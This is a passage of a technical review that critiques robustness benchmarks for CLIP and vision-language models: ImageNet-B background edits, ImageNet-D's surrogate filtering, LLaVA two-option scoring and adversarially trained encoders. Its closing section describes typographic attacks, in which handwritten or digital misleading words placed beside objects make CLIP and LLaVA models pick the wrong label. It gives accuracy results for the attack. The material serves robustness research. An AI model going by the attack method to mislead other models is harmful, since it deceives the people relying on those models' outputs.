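The table gives the zero-shot accuracy of seven CLIP models on ImageNet-B1000, in per cent.

| CLIP encoder | Original | Class label | Caption | Colour | Texture | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.7 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 50.5 | 51.7 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.8 | 77.0 | 68.4 | 54.8 | 53.2 | 24.4 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.3 | 82.1 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 30.3 |
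| ResNet-50x16 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 68.8 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 25.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4 | 83.7 | 72.3 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 34.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 79.2 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 48.2 |

Malik and colleagues also tested seven EVA-CLIP models, which modify CLIP to stabilise large-scale training, and seven standard ImageNet classifiers. The next table compares the averages, with the change from the original photographs in brackets.

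| Background | CLIP | EVA-CLIP | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.43 | 91.74 | 97.71 |
| Class label | 81.59 (+4.16) | 91.66 (−0.08) | 94.70 (−3.01) |
| Caption | 71.49 (−5.94) | 83.97 (−7.77) | 91.08 (−6.63) |
| Colour | 59.14 (−18.29) | 80.55 (−11.19) | 83.37 (−14.34) |
| Texture | 58.88 (−18.55) | 80.10 (−11.64) | 81.55 (−16.16) |
| Adversarial | 32.87 (−44.56) | 64.19 (−27.55) | 21.65 (−76.06) |

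The paper reports a 46.25-point drop for CLIP on adversarial backgrounds, which doesn't match its own accuracies. That figure is 32.87 subtracted from 79.12, CLIP's average on the full set of 5,505 photographs, so the error probably came from mixing the two sets.

The colour and texture scores are also worst cases, because Malik and colleagues report only the most damaging of four prompts for each. On the full set, CLIP averaged 61% with the "colourful" prompt but 64% to 65% with red, green or blue.

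Larger networks account for some of EVA-CLIP's advantage. With a ViT-B/16, EVA-CLIP drops 16.0 points on coloured backgrounds, while the matching CLIP model drops 18.4. With a ViT-L/14, the drops are 10.4 points for EVA-CLIP and 18.3 for CLIP.

The caption backgrounds are the closest to a control, since they are generated from prompts that describe roughly the original scene. CLIP still loses 6 points on them. That loss could come from poor captions, artefacts or changes to the object, and the same problems may affect the other backgrounds.

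CLIP also becomes less accurate when a helpful background is removed. On the full set, its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.3% when Malik and colleagues blanked out the background, compared with 61.2% on coloured backgrounds and 59.8% on textured ones. Most of the loss on coloured and textured backgrounds could therefore come from missing context, and a smaller part from the new pattern itself. The comparison is rough because a blank background is also unnatural.

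For at least one model, the wording of the test sentences also contributes to the drop. The largest EVA-CLIP model fell from 95.8% to 88.3% on coloured backgrounds with the usual sentences, such as "a photo of a fish". It recovered to 93.0% when the sentences also mentioned the vivid, colourful background, so much of the object information was evidently still in the image vector. But a user would have to know the background in advance to write such sentences.

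The only evidence on text output comes from BLIP-2. Malik and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar its captions were before and after the edit. Similarity was 0.84 for caption backgrounds, 0.66 for colour and 0.62 for adversarial ones. But a good caption should change when the background changes, so low similarity may not mean that BLIP-2 failed to recognise the object.

### Why class-label backgrounds help CLIP

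The gain is unlikely to be chance, as it appears in all seven CLIP models and averages 3.8 points on the full set. Part of the reason why CLIP gains and the ImageNet classifiers lose is that CLIP has more errors to correct. Suppose a new background corrects a share $f$ of a model's errors and spoils a share $b$ of its correct answers. If the model's original accuracy is $p$, its accuracy changes by

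$$\Delta=f(1-p)-b\,p.$$

With $f=31.5\%$ and $b=3.8\%$, this formula reproduces the average changes for both CLIP and the ImageNet classifiers. It also predicts a change of −0.9 points for EVA-CLIP, close to the actual −0.1. So the three families could respond to the new backgrounds in the same way and still show changes of opposite sign.

Low starting accuracy doesn't fully explain CLIP's gain, however. Malik and colleagues tested 24 adversarially trained ResNets, many of which started with accuracy as low as CLIP's, and none gained more than 2.9 points. One ResNet-50 rose from 72.4% to 72.5%, while CLIP's ViT-B/32 rose from 73.9% to 78.5%.

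Malik and colleagues suggest that CLIP gains because a CLIP text encoder guides the generator. The prompt is nearly identical to the sentence CLIP uses to classify the image, so the generator might produce what CLIP associates with that sentence.

A direct link is doubtful because the generator's text encoder does not come from any of the tested models. The main text of *ObjectCompose* names the second version of Stable Diffusion as the generator. According to Stability AI's *stable diffusion 2 inpainting* model card, that version uses the text encoder of OpenCLIP ViT-H, which was trained separately from the seven OpenAI models in the test. OpenCLIP ViT-H was trained by the same method, however, and may share many associations with them.

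An appendix to *ObjectCompose* instead lists weights from the first version. Hugging Face's *stable diffusion inpainting* model card for that version gives the text encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the seven. If sharing an encoder caused the gain, ViT-L/14 should have gained the most, but it gained the least, at 1 point. However, it also had the fewest errors to correct.

The generator also uses the same text encoder for every prompt, yet CLIP loses accuracy on backgrounds generated from captions. The cause of the gain must therefore involve prompting with the class name alone. Such prompts may make the generator add typical surroundings, such as snow around a dog sled, or more copies of the object.

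Tests in which Malik and colleagues hid the object support this. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of CLIP and DINOv2 on the full ImageNet-B set.

| Background | CLIP, whole image | CLIP, object hidden | DINOv2, whole image | DINOv2, object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 20.1 | 97.5 | 39.0 |
| Class label | 82.9 | 34.6 | 95.9 | 54.7 |
| Caption | 72.2 | 24.6 | 91.8 | 40.6 |
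| Colour | 61.2 | 6.3 | 88.9 | 5.5 |
| Texture | 59.8 | 6.0 | 88.4 | 5.2 |

When the object is hidden, class-label backgrounds raise accuracy by about 15 points for both CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so the extra information must be visible in the image rather than depend on an association specific to CLIP and the generator. Visible clues alone don't determine accuracy on whole images, however. Caption backgrounds also contain slightly more clues than the original backgrounds, but both models are less accurate on whole images with caption backgrounds than on the originals.

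Some of the clues may be parts of the object itself. Inpainting models often extend an object beyond its mask, as Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, showed. They compared the object's mask before repainting, $m_i$, with its mask afterwards, $m_o$, and calculated the added area as a share of the image:

$$E=\text{area}(m_o\cup m_i)-\text{area}(m_i).$$

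When Stable Diffusion 2 generated new backgrounds for ImageNet photographs, it extended the original objects by an average of 12% of the image's area. Malik and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing large objects and slightly widening the masks.

Their own mask comparison suggests that the problem remained. They ran FastSAM on the repainted images and compared the new masks with the old ones. With colour and texture backgrounds, about 90% of images had an overlap of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical masks, compared with only 65% with class-label backgrounds. Either the object had grown, or FastSAM had marked something else, possibly a second copy.

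The evidence therefore supports the class-typical content explanation more directly than the text-encoder explanation, though both could be true. Repeating the test with a generator whose text encoder has no connection to CLIP would help separate them. If CLIP still gained as much, the text encoder could not be the cause.

### When editing damages the label

An edit that distorts the object can make the label wrong, or leave an object that is much harder to identify. The measured drop then no longer shows the effect of the background. If a share $q$ of the edited images no longer match their labels, a model with true accuracy $A$ scores roughly

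$$A_{\text{measured}}\approx(1-q)A,$$

even if the edit has no other effect.

Prabhu and colleagues checked LANCE for this by passing photographs through the generator with their captions unchanged, and CLIP's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. They also showed 50 edited images to 15 people, who found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. With $q=5\%$ and CLIP's original accuracy of 56.3%, wrong labels would account for about 3 of the 8 points that CLIP lost. This estimate is uncertain because so few images were checked.

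The reconstruction test shows that regenerating an unchanged scene does little harm, but it does not show whether the object stays intact when the scene is changed. In the human study, background edits scored lowest for making the requested change, because they sometimes altered the wrong part of the image.

Malik and colleagues tested whether LANCE's background edits also changed the object. They used LANCE to change the backgrounds of photographs in ImageNet-B1000, then blanked out the background in both the original and edited versions. If LANCE had changed only the background, accuracy would have been the same on both. The seven ImageNet classifiers averaged 84.4% on the original objects and 71.6% on the edited ones.

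That 12.8-point difference is about as large as the 12.3 points the same classifiers lost on the complete LANCE images, so much of the LANCE drop on this set seems to come from altered objects. The two figures can't simply be subtracted, because objects are harder to recognise without a background, and a mask may cut off part of an object that has moved.

CLIP lost 17.7 points on LANCE images in this comparison, nearly as much as on coloured backgrounds. Malik and colleagues didn't run the masked test on CLIP, so it is unclear how much of that loss has the same cause. A distorted object can also keep a plausible label, which may be why the human study found so little damage. Prabhu and colleagues used only 15 classes, and LANCE may work less well on the 500 classes in ImageNet-B1000.

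### How the choice of photographs affects the comparison

Malik and colleagues chose the photographs using the same seven ImageNet classifiers that appear in the tables. They kept the images that these models classified correctly, which is the reverse of difficulty filtering.

Their average of 97.7% on the original photographs is therefore partly due to the selection. A classifier may have recognised some of these photographs only by a narrow margin, or with help from the background. The selection kept those successes and discarded many of the failures, so almost any change to the images would lower the score.

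CLIP was not used to choose the photographs, but it still benefits from the selection, because photographs that seven classifiers recognise tend to be easy. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 87.8% on them, compared with about 75.5% on ImageNet as a whole. The set still includes photographs that CLIP gets wrong, so its accuracy can rise as well as fall on the generated backgrounds.

The selection of photographs probably exaggerates the classifiers' losses relative to CLIP's. But CLIP still loses more points than the classifiers on colour and texture, so the selection can't explain its weakness there. CLIP's lower starting accuracy might explain it, if CLIP recognises more of the photographs by a narrow margin. Effective robustness can't be used to test this, because the classifiers' reference scores, all between 95.5% and 99.1%, are too close together to show a trend. Using classifiers outside the test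 to choose the photographs would make the comparison fairer.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Malik and colleagues did not test any robust CLIP encoders. Their adversarially trained models are ResNets that classify ImageNet photographs without using text. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-B1000 after standard training and after adversarial training with four perturbation budgets.

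| Training budget | Original | Class label | Caption | Colour | Texture | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 87.9 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 10.8 |
| 2/255 | 89.3 | 88.5 | 83.7 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 17.1 |
| 4/255 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 79.0 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 18.1 |
| 8/255 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 67.9 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 16.6 |

Adversarial training makes coloured backgrounds more harmful, widening the gap from 10 points with standard training to 24 with the smallest budget and 33 with the largest. Texture backgrounds show a similar pattern. But on caption backgrounds the gap stays between 4 and 7 points at every budget, so adversarially trained networks have no general difficulty with repainted scenes.

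A vivid background may be especially distracting for a network that has learned to ignore faint detail, such as the markings that distinguish two similar animals. This would fit the large drops in performance that hardened encoders show on fog and low contrast, but nobody has tested this idea on these images.

Adversarially optimised backgrounds seem to show the opposite effect. Accuracy rises with the adversarial training budget up to 4/255 for ResNet-50 and up to 8/255 for a wider version of the network, whose accuracy increases from 13.9% to 32.0%. However, the attack targeted the standard ResNet-50, so that network's 2.0% is a misleading baseline. A ViT-S that the attack did not target scores 32.1% without adversarial training. The wide ResNet still has the smaller drop, from 78.7% to 32.0%, compared with 97.5% to 32.1% for the ViT-S.

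Li and colleagues found less benefit from adversarial training on ImageNet-E. On busy backgrounds, a standard ResNet-50 lost 13.4 points of accuracy and an adversarially trained one lost 13.6. When the backgrounds were generated with adversarial guidance, the standard model lost 29.9 points and the adversarially trained one lost 37.9. Training a model to resist small pixel changes therefore doesn't reliably make it robust to adversarially generated backgrounds.

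TeCoA is the robust CLIP encoder trained most like these ResNets, so it might share their weakness on vivid backgrounds. Nothing in FARE's objective would remove CLIP's existing 18-point drop on colour and texture.

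## ImageNet-D: generated images selected because models fail on them

Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D with an image generator, without starting from photographs. Standard CLIP recognised about 95% of the unfiltered pictures, a better score than it gets on ImageNet's photographs. But the published test set contains only a small fraction of them, selected because four chosen models all misclassified them. A related CLIP encoder scores 22% on this set.

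### How the images were made and chosen

The classes are the 113 that ImageNet and ObjectNet have in common. Zhang and colleagues combined each class with every entry in three lists from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts, and gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 2.1:

- 468 backgrounds, as in "A backpack in the wheat field".
- 47 textures, as in "A knitted backpack".
- 32 materials, as in "A backpack made of leather".

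This makes 61,811 combinations. The class named in the prompt became the image's label.

The next step, difficulty filtering, kept only the images that all four surrogate models misclassified. These models were three CLIP encoders (ViT-L/14, the same network at 336 pixels, and ResNet-50) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. After human checks, 4,835 images remained, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. Background images therefore carry 78% of the weight in any overall score.

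The paper doesn't give the size of the original pool, but in a later experiment Zhang and colleagues trained a network on 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. If those images came from the same pool, the pool held at least 116,000 images, and ImageNet-D is at most about 4% of it.

Human checks are essential after a filter like this, because it keeps mislabeled images along with hard ones. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 generated images don't show the object in the prompt. All four surrogates will probably disagree with the labels on those 10. If they also all misclassify 30 of the correctly labeled images, the filter keeps 40 images, and a quarter of them have wrong labels, compared with 1% before filtering.

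A similar problem occurs with text. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets using 18 models. The examples that remained were disproportionately ones whose labels people disagreed about.

For ImageNet-D, graduate students checked the images first, and crowd workers then assessed a sample. For each image, the workers were asked whether they could recognise the named object and whether the object shown could be used as the named object. Each batch included hidden tests, such as a ladle labelled as a chair, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed them. The remaining 679 workers reached 91.09% agreement.

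Agreement doesn't exactly measure label accuracy, but even if the other 9% of labels were all wrong, a perfect model would still score about 91%, so faulty labels can't explain most of the errors on ImageNet-D. But the second question is fairly lenient. A strangely shaped object might pass because someone could sit on it, even if a model could reasonably give it another name.

### Accuracy before and after selection

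The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent for the CLIP encoders ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16. Only ViT-L/14 was a surrogate. "Filtered ImageNet" contains real ImageNet photographs that all the surrogates misclassified.

| Test set | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.6 | 68.0 |
| ObjectNet | 66.9 | 54.9 |
| Generated pool, backgrounds | 95.8 | Not reported |
| Generated pool, textures | 94.0 | Not reported |
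| Generated pool, materials | 93.8 | Not reported |
| Filtered ImageNet | 0 by design | 11.1 |
| ImageNet-D | 0 by design | 21.9 |

ViT-L/14 is 19 to 21 points more accurate on the unfiltered pool than on ImageNet, while ViT-B/16 is 46 points less accurate on the final set than on ImageNet. The pool and the final set share the same generator, prompts and classes.

The comparison has a hole in it, because Zhang and colleagues don't report one encoder on both sets. ViT-L/14 can't fill the hole, since its score on the final set says only that it was a surrogate. But ViT-B/16 could easily do well on the pool and badly on ImageNet-D. If $s$ is the share of the pool that survives the filter, then

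$$A_{\text{pool}}=(1-s)\,A_{\text{discarded}}+s\,A_{\text{kept}}.$$

With $s=4.2\%$, an encoder that recognised every discarded image but only 21.9% of the kept ones would still score 96.7% on the whole pool, because the kept images are too few to affect the average much.

Applying the same kind of selection to real ImageNet photographs lowers ViT-B/16's accuracy from 68.0% to 11.1%. This 57-point drop is larger than the model's drop on ImageNet-D, so a gap of 46 points there is no evidence that generated images are harder than real ones. Zhang and colleagues present the result as evidence that generated images are as useful as photographs for finding failures. Label errors may exaggerate the drop on photographs, since the paper mentions human checks only for the generated set.

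Selection can make the easiest kind of change look like the hardest. Backgrounds were the easiest part of the pool for ViT-L/14, but they are the hardest part of the final set for CLIP's ViT-B/32, which scores 18.7% on backgrounds, 30.4% on materials and 33.3% on textures.

The remaining errors are often understandable. CLIP labels a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks, and a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. When Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet-D pictures to search for similar ImageNet photographs, CLIP often returned ones with a similar background or an object that belongs in that background. This fits the finding from rendered animals that changing the background moves CLIP's image vectors in a consistent direction. Such confusions are uncommon, however, since the unfiltered pool contains many odd backgrounds against which CLIP still classifies the object correctly.

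### Which classes could CLIP choose from?

Some of CLIP's gain on the pool may come from having fewer class names to choose from. Zhang and colleagues don't state which class names they used for each test, but their results give some indication.

The list for ImageNet was probably the full 1,000 classes, because ViT-L/14's score is within a point of the 75.5% that Wang and colleagues reported for it on the full benchmark. The list for the generated images was probably the 113 shared classes, because the paper prints the prediction "Mixing/salad bowl", ObjectNet's name for the class ImageNet calls "mixing bowl".

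A later rerun is also consistent with the original test having used a short list of labels. Sahota tested CLIP's ViT-B/32 using only the labels that occur in the dataset, in *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, a software company's tutorial from February 2025. The model scored 25.1%, compared with 21.6% in the original paper. Small differences in class names or image processing could explain the gap, but the original test could also have used 1,000 classes, since a shorter list tends to raise accuracy.

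If the lists did differ, the pool's 19-to-21-point advantage over ImageNet is too large and the 46-point gap on the final set is too small. ObjectNet is a better reference because it has the same 113 classes. CLIP scores 27 to 29 points higher on the pool than on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints. The ideal reference would be CLIP's score on ImageNet photographs of the 113 classes, with only those classes as options, but the paper doesn't report it.

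It is also unclear why a baseline ResNet-50 scores 10.2% on ImageNet-D in the paper's comparison of training methods. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was one of the surrogate models whose failures determined which images were kept, so it should score zero. The baseline may have used different weights or a different procedure from the filter. It is therefore risky to compare models on this set when their scores differ by only a few points.

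### Transferable failure

A test set that defeats only the models used to build it would be of little use. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether the failures are transferable, meaning that images misclassified by the surrogates also cause low accuracy in models that had no part in the selection. With $k$ surrogates $f_1,\dots,f_k$, the images that pass the filter are

$$T_k=\{(x,y): f_1(x)\neq y,\;\dots,\;f_k(x)\neq y\}.$$

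They increased $k$ from one to eight and measured three target models, CLIP's ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, on each $T_k$. The targets' accuracy fell with each increase in $k$, though more slowly after four. If models made their errors independently, accuracy would be the same on every $T_k$ as on the whole pool. The final set uses four surrogates.

The curve shows that errors are correlated, which can happen for two reasons. Some images are hard for almost any model because the object is small, distorted or ambiguous. Others are hard only for models with similar training. Adding different kinds of surrogates removes the second group, but adding more CLIP encoders mostly doesn't. Five of the eight candidate surrogates were CLIP models.

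The three targets were fairly similar to the surrogates. ViT-B/16 is a CLIP model from the same developer, and LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14. Stronger evidence of transfer comes from ImageNet classifiers that weren't used in the final selection. Fourteen convolutional networks and three vision transformers all scored between 7% and 15% on ImageNet-D. The paper doesn't report their accuracy on the unfiltered pool, so it's unclear how much of their low accuracy is due to the filter.

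The classifiers probably fail partly because they are unfamiliar with generated images. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus the 111,098 generated images that were easy for the surrogates. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%, higher than that of CLIP's ViT-B/16. Adding the same number of ImageNet photographs instead raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet, which contains real photographs, the generated images raised accuracy from 21.5% to 26.1%, while the extra photographs raised it to 24.8%.

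Four training methods that reduced a ResNet-50's errors on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C did not improve its accuracy on ImageNet-D, which stayed the same or fell by up to 1.5 points. However, these scores are so close to the floor that a method has little room to show any benefit.

### Three of the four surrogates are CLIP models

The choice of surrogates puts CLIP at a disadvantage. Three CLIP encoders misclassified every image in ImageNet-D, so the set contains images that CLIP typically gets wrong and leaves out those that only other kinds of model get wrong. CLIP still scores higher than the ImageNet classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for matching network types.

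| Network | Training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 67.7 | 32.3 | 12.6 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 62.5 | 42.9 | 22.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 65.0 | 27.6 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 64.1 | 43.7 | 21.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 72.1 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 68.0 | 54.9 | 21.9 |

CLIP leads by 9 to 14 points in each pair despite slightly lower ImageNet accuracy, so it appears to have positive effective robustness on ImageNet-D. Its true lead could be larger because the filter mainly disadvantaged CLIP.

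Two things complicate this. As with the class-label backgrounds, the generator's CLIP-style text encoder may make the pool easier for CLIP than for other models. The classifiers' ImageNet scores also look too low. The pilot study gave 77.4% for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101, almost 10 points higher than the score here, while its CLIP results are within a point of those here. Using the higher scores would increase CLIP's effective robustness, but the discrepancy makes any fitted baseline doubtful.

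The three CLIP models score within 0.4 points of one another on ImageNet-D, less than the statistical uncertainty for a set of this size, so the benchmark can't separate them. On ObjectNet, ViT-B/16 is 11 to 12 points ahead of the other two. One plausible reason for the difference is that ViT-B/16 most resembles the two ViT-L/14 surrogates, so the filter removed more of the images that model would have classified correctly.

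Phang and colleagues observed both effects in language models. They used AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal vectors and removes the examples those classifiers get right. When the strongest model did the filtering, every model scored 45% or less on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, although most had scored 80% to 90% on the full test. The scores were so close that a few examples could change the ranking, which also depended on which model had done the filtering. Models built on the same pretrained network as the filtering model did especially badly.

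The parallel is limited because AFLite is a different procedure and nobody has repeated the experiment with ImageNet-D's images. A simple test would be to filter the same pool with four ImageNet classifiers, then with four encoders from another family, and see whether CLIP's position changes. ImageNet-A has a similar problem because it used a single ResNet-50 as its filter.

### LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 with two options

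VLMs that answer in words had the easier task of choosing between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highest. Zhang and colleagues used the same two-option format for stylised images. LLaVA's accuracy was 29.67 percentage points lower on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet, and MiniGPT-4's was 16.81 points lower.

These drops look small beside CLIP's 46 points partly because of lucky guesses. The usual correction assumes that a model recognises the object in a share $k$ of the images and picks at random in the rest. Its measured accuracy $a$ is then

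$$a=k+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-k),\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2a-1.$$

The correction lowers MiniGPT-4's score from 88.77% to 77.5% on ImageNet and from 71.96% to 43.9% on ImageNet-D. The drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-D is then about 34 points, exactly double the uncorrected drop. The next table shows the same correction for the other models, with values in per cent and drops in percentage points. The number after each LLaVA-NeXT model's name is the size of its language model in billions of parameters.

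| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop | Corrected ImageNet-D | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 16.8 | 43.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 49.7 | 29.7 | −0.7 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 72.0 | 17.1 | 43.9 | 34.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | 86.8 | 72.9 | 13.9 | 45.8 | 27.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 85.8 | 64.8 | 21.1 | 29.5 | 42.1 |

LLaVA's corrected score is just below zero, although a share of recognised images cannot be negative. Its overall accuracy is close enough to 50% for chance to explain this, but its accuracy on materials is not. LLaVA chose correctly on only 36.3% of the 573 materials images, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have favoured the wrong option.

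This is what one would expect from the way the wrong option was chosen. If a model that fails to recognise the object picks the correct option with probability $g$ instead of one half, the correction becomes

$$k=\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

With the same $g$ on both test sets, MiniGPT-4's corrected drop could be anywhere from 17 points ($g=0$) to 34 points ($g=0.5$). But $g$ is probably lower on ImageNet-D, because CLIP's strongest wrong class scored above the correct one during selection, while on ordinary photographs it usually scores below. If $g$ were 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on ImageNet-D, MiniGPT-4's drop would be 18 points, so 34 points is better treated as a high estimate.

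The encoder doesn't fully determine these results. LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 both use types of CLIP network that served as surrogates, yet LLaVA loses 30 points and LLaVA-1.5 loses 17. LLaVA-1.5 has higher resolution, a better connection between encoder and language model, and different training, any of which could have helped. Zhang and colleagues note that LLaVA-NeXT does worse than LLaVA-1.5 despite doing better on other benchmarks. That is true of the version with the 34-billion-parameter language model, but the smaller version does slightly better than LLaVA-1.5.

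### CLIP and LLaVA with the same options

The gap between CLIP's 22% and LLaVA's 50% is weak evidence of the language model's contribution, because CLIP had many more options. Tu and colleagues gave both models the same four options: the correct class and three wrong ones. They also varied which model chose the wrong options, each time using the three wrong classes to which that model assigned the highest confidence for the image.

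The table shows percentage accuracy on the background images. Both LLaVA models use the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna as their language model. "CLIP" is the ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which was one of ImageNet-D's surrogates. SigLIP was trained on different web data.

| Wrong options chosen by | CLIP alone | LLaVA with CLIP | SigLIP alone | LLaVA with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 92 |
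| SigLIP | 23 | 57 | 65 | 59 |
| CLIP | 14 | 57 | 69 | 59 |

CLIP's accuracy on the same pictures ranges from 14% to 90%, depending on which wrong options are offered with the correct one. Most of the pictures must therefore show enough for CLIP to tell the object from many other classes, but usually not from the one or two classes that CLIP confuses with it.

LLaVA's language model seems to help CLIP a great deal when the answer options are hard. LLaVA beats CLIP by 43 points on backgrounds, 31 on materials and 29 on textures when the wrong options are CLIP's strongest mistakes. Tu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA has an advantage when CLIP's image and text vectors are difficult to match. When they match easily, the language model may overinterpret the visual information and do worse.

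Selection is a simpler explanation for much of the gain. This CLIP encoder had already misclassified the images, and in one row of the table the wrong options were the ones it scored highest. Almost any other way of using the encoder's output would do better under those conditions. LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder and receives a grid of features instead of a single image vector, so it won't make exactly the same mistakes.

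The results for SigLIP, which wasn't a surrogate, support this explanation. SigLIP alone beats LLaVA with SigLIP in all 27 comparisons (three language models, three image types and three sets of options), even when the wrong options were SigLIP's own strongest mistakes. Adding a language model therefore doesn't generally recover what the encoder misses on generated images.

The language model still affects the score. When CLIP is the encoder and is also used to choose the answer options, LLaVA scores 57% on backgrounds with Vicuna, 49% with Llama 2 and 37% with Mistral. Changing the encoder from CLIP to SigLIP adds only 2 points to the Vicuna version's score, though SigLIP alone scores 55 points higher than CLIP alone. On natural shifts, the *VLM Robustness* notes found instead that the encoder mattered most. The filter may explain the difference, since it lowers CLIP's own score far more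 than the score of a LLaVA built on it.

CLIP's 14% accuracy doesn't fit how ImageNet-D was built. When the wrong options are the three wrong classes a model scores highest, the model answers correctly only if it ranks the correct class first in the full list. CLIP's 14% should therefore equal its ordinary zero-shot accuracy, which should be zero because this encoder was a surrogate, and images were kept only if the surrogates misclassified them. Tu and colleagues probably used different sentences, class names or a different class list from the original filter. By the same reasoning, SigLIP's ordinary zero-shot accuracy on the set is about 65% for backgrounds and 61% for materials and textures.

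### Newer encoders and robust CLIP

The available scores are old by the standards of the field. Besides SigLIP, the only newer encoder with a known result is AIMv2, which learns by predicting pieces of images and text in sequence. Sahota measured 41.9% for AIMv2 and 25.1% for CLIP's ViT-B/32, but the two aren't directly comparable because AIMv2 is larger and processes the image in smaller patches. AIMv2 and SigLIP also benefit from a test set filtered against CLIP. No ImageNet-D results are known for VLMs released in 2025 or 2026, and the LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 scores don't indicate how these newer models would perform.

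There are also no known ImageNet-D scores for FARE, TeCoA or any other robust CLIP encoder. Testing them would be easy, but the results would be hard to interpret because FARE and TeCoA start from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. That model was a surrogate used to select the images, so it scores zero or close to it by design. Adversarial training changes the encoder's vectors, which would probably turn some of its errors into correct answers by chance. The resulting encoder would then appear more robust than the original even if it had become worse at recognising generated images.

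For example, suppose the filter keeps 4% of a pool of images. CLIP recognises none of the kept images and 99% of the others, while a hardened encoder recognises 10% of the kept images and 90% of the others. The hardened encoder scores 10 points higher than CLIP on the filtered set but about 8 points lower on the whole pool (86.8% versus 95.0%).

A fair test would give each encoder the same 113 options on an unfiltered pool of images, which anyone could regenerate from the published prompts and generator. FARE4 might lose much less on this pool than the 25 points it lost on ObjectNet, because most of the generated images are easy for CLIP, and FARE4 lost nothing on Caltech 101, which is also easy.

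## Misleading words and searched prompts, in real and synthetic images

ImageNet-D has no photographs of the same objects in the same odd places, so its results can't separate the effect of an unusual scene from the effect of the generator. Misleading text allows a closer comparison, because a person can write the wrong word next to an object by hand, and a program can add the same word to a photograph of that object.

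If someone puts a note reading "taxi" beside a clock, CLIP may label the picture as a taxi. Researchers call this a typographic attack. CLIP probably learned to respond to writing because many web images contain words that also appear in their captions. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the word is visible, and the attacker doesn't have to compute it for a particular model.

### Handwritten and digital words

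In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) made three versions of each of 1,162 scenes. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. The photographs cover 660 objects and 206 words.

- SCAM contains the original photographs with the handwritten word.
- NoSCAM hides the word by painting over the note in its own colour.
- SynthSCAM puts the same word back digitally, in a standard font and the colour of the original ink.

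The photographs in which the notes are covered are the reference set. Each model chooses between two labels, the object and the written word. CLIP does this by zero-shot classification, and models such as LLaVA answer a multiple-choice question. A score below 50% means the model tends to choose the written word.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. All the LLaVA models use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels as their encoder.

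| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 96.5 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 97.6 | 39.7 | 20.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 99.1 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16, 384 pixels | 99.7 | 87.3 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
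| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 encoders and found that accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with handwritten words and 36 points with digital ones. OpenAI's encoders did much worse than average. The ViT-L/14 that FARE and TeCoA start from lost 59 points with handwritten words and 73 with digital ones.

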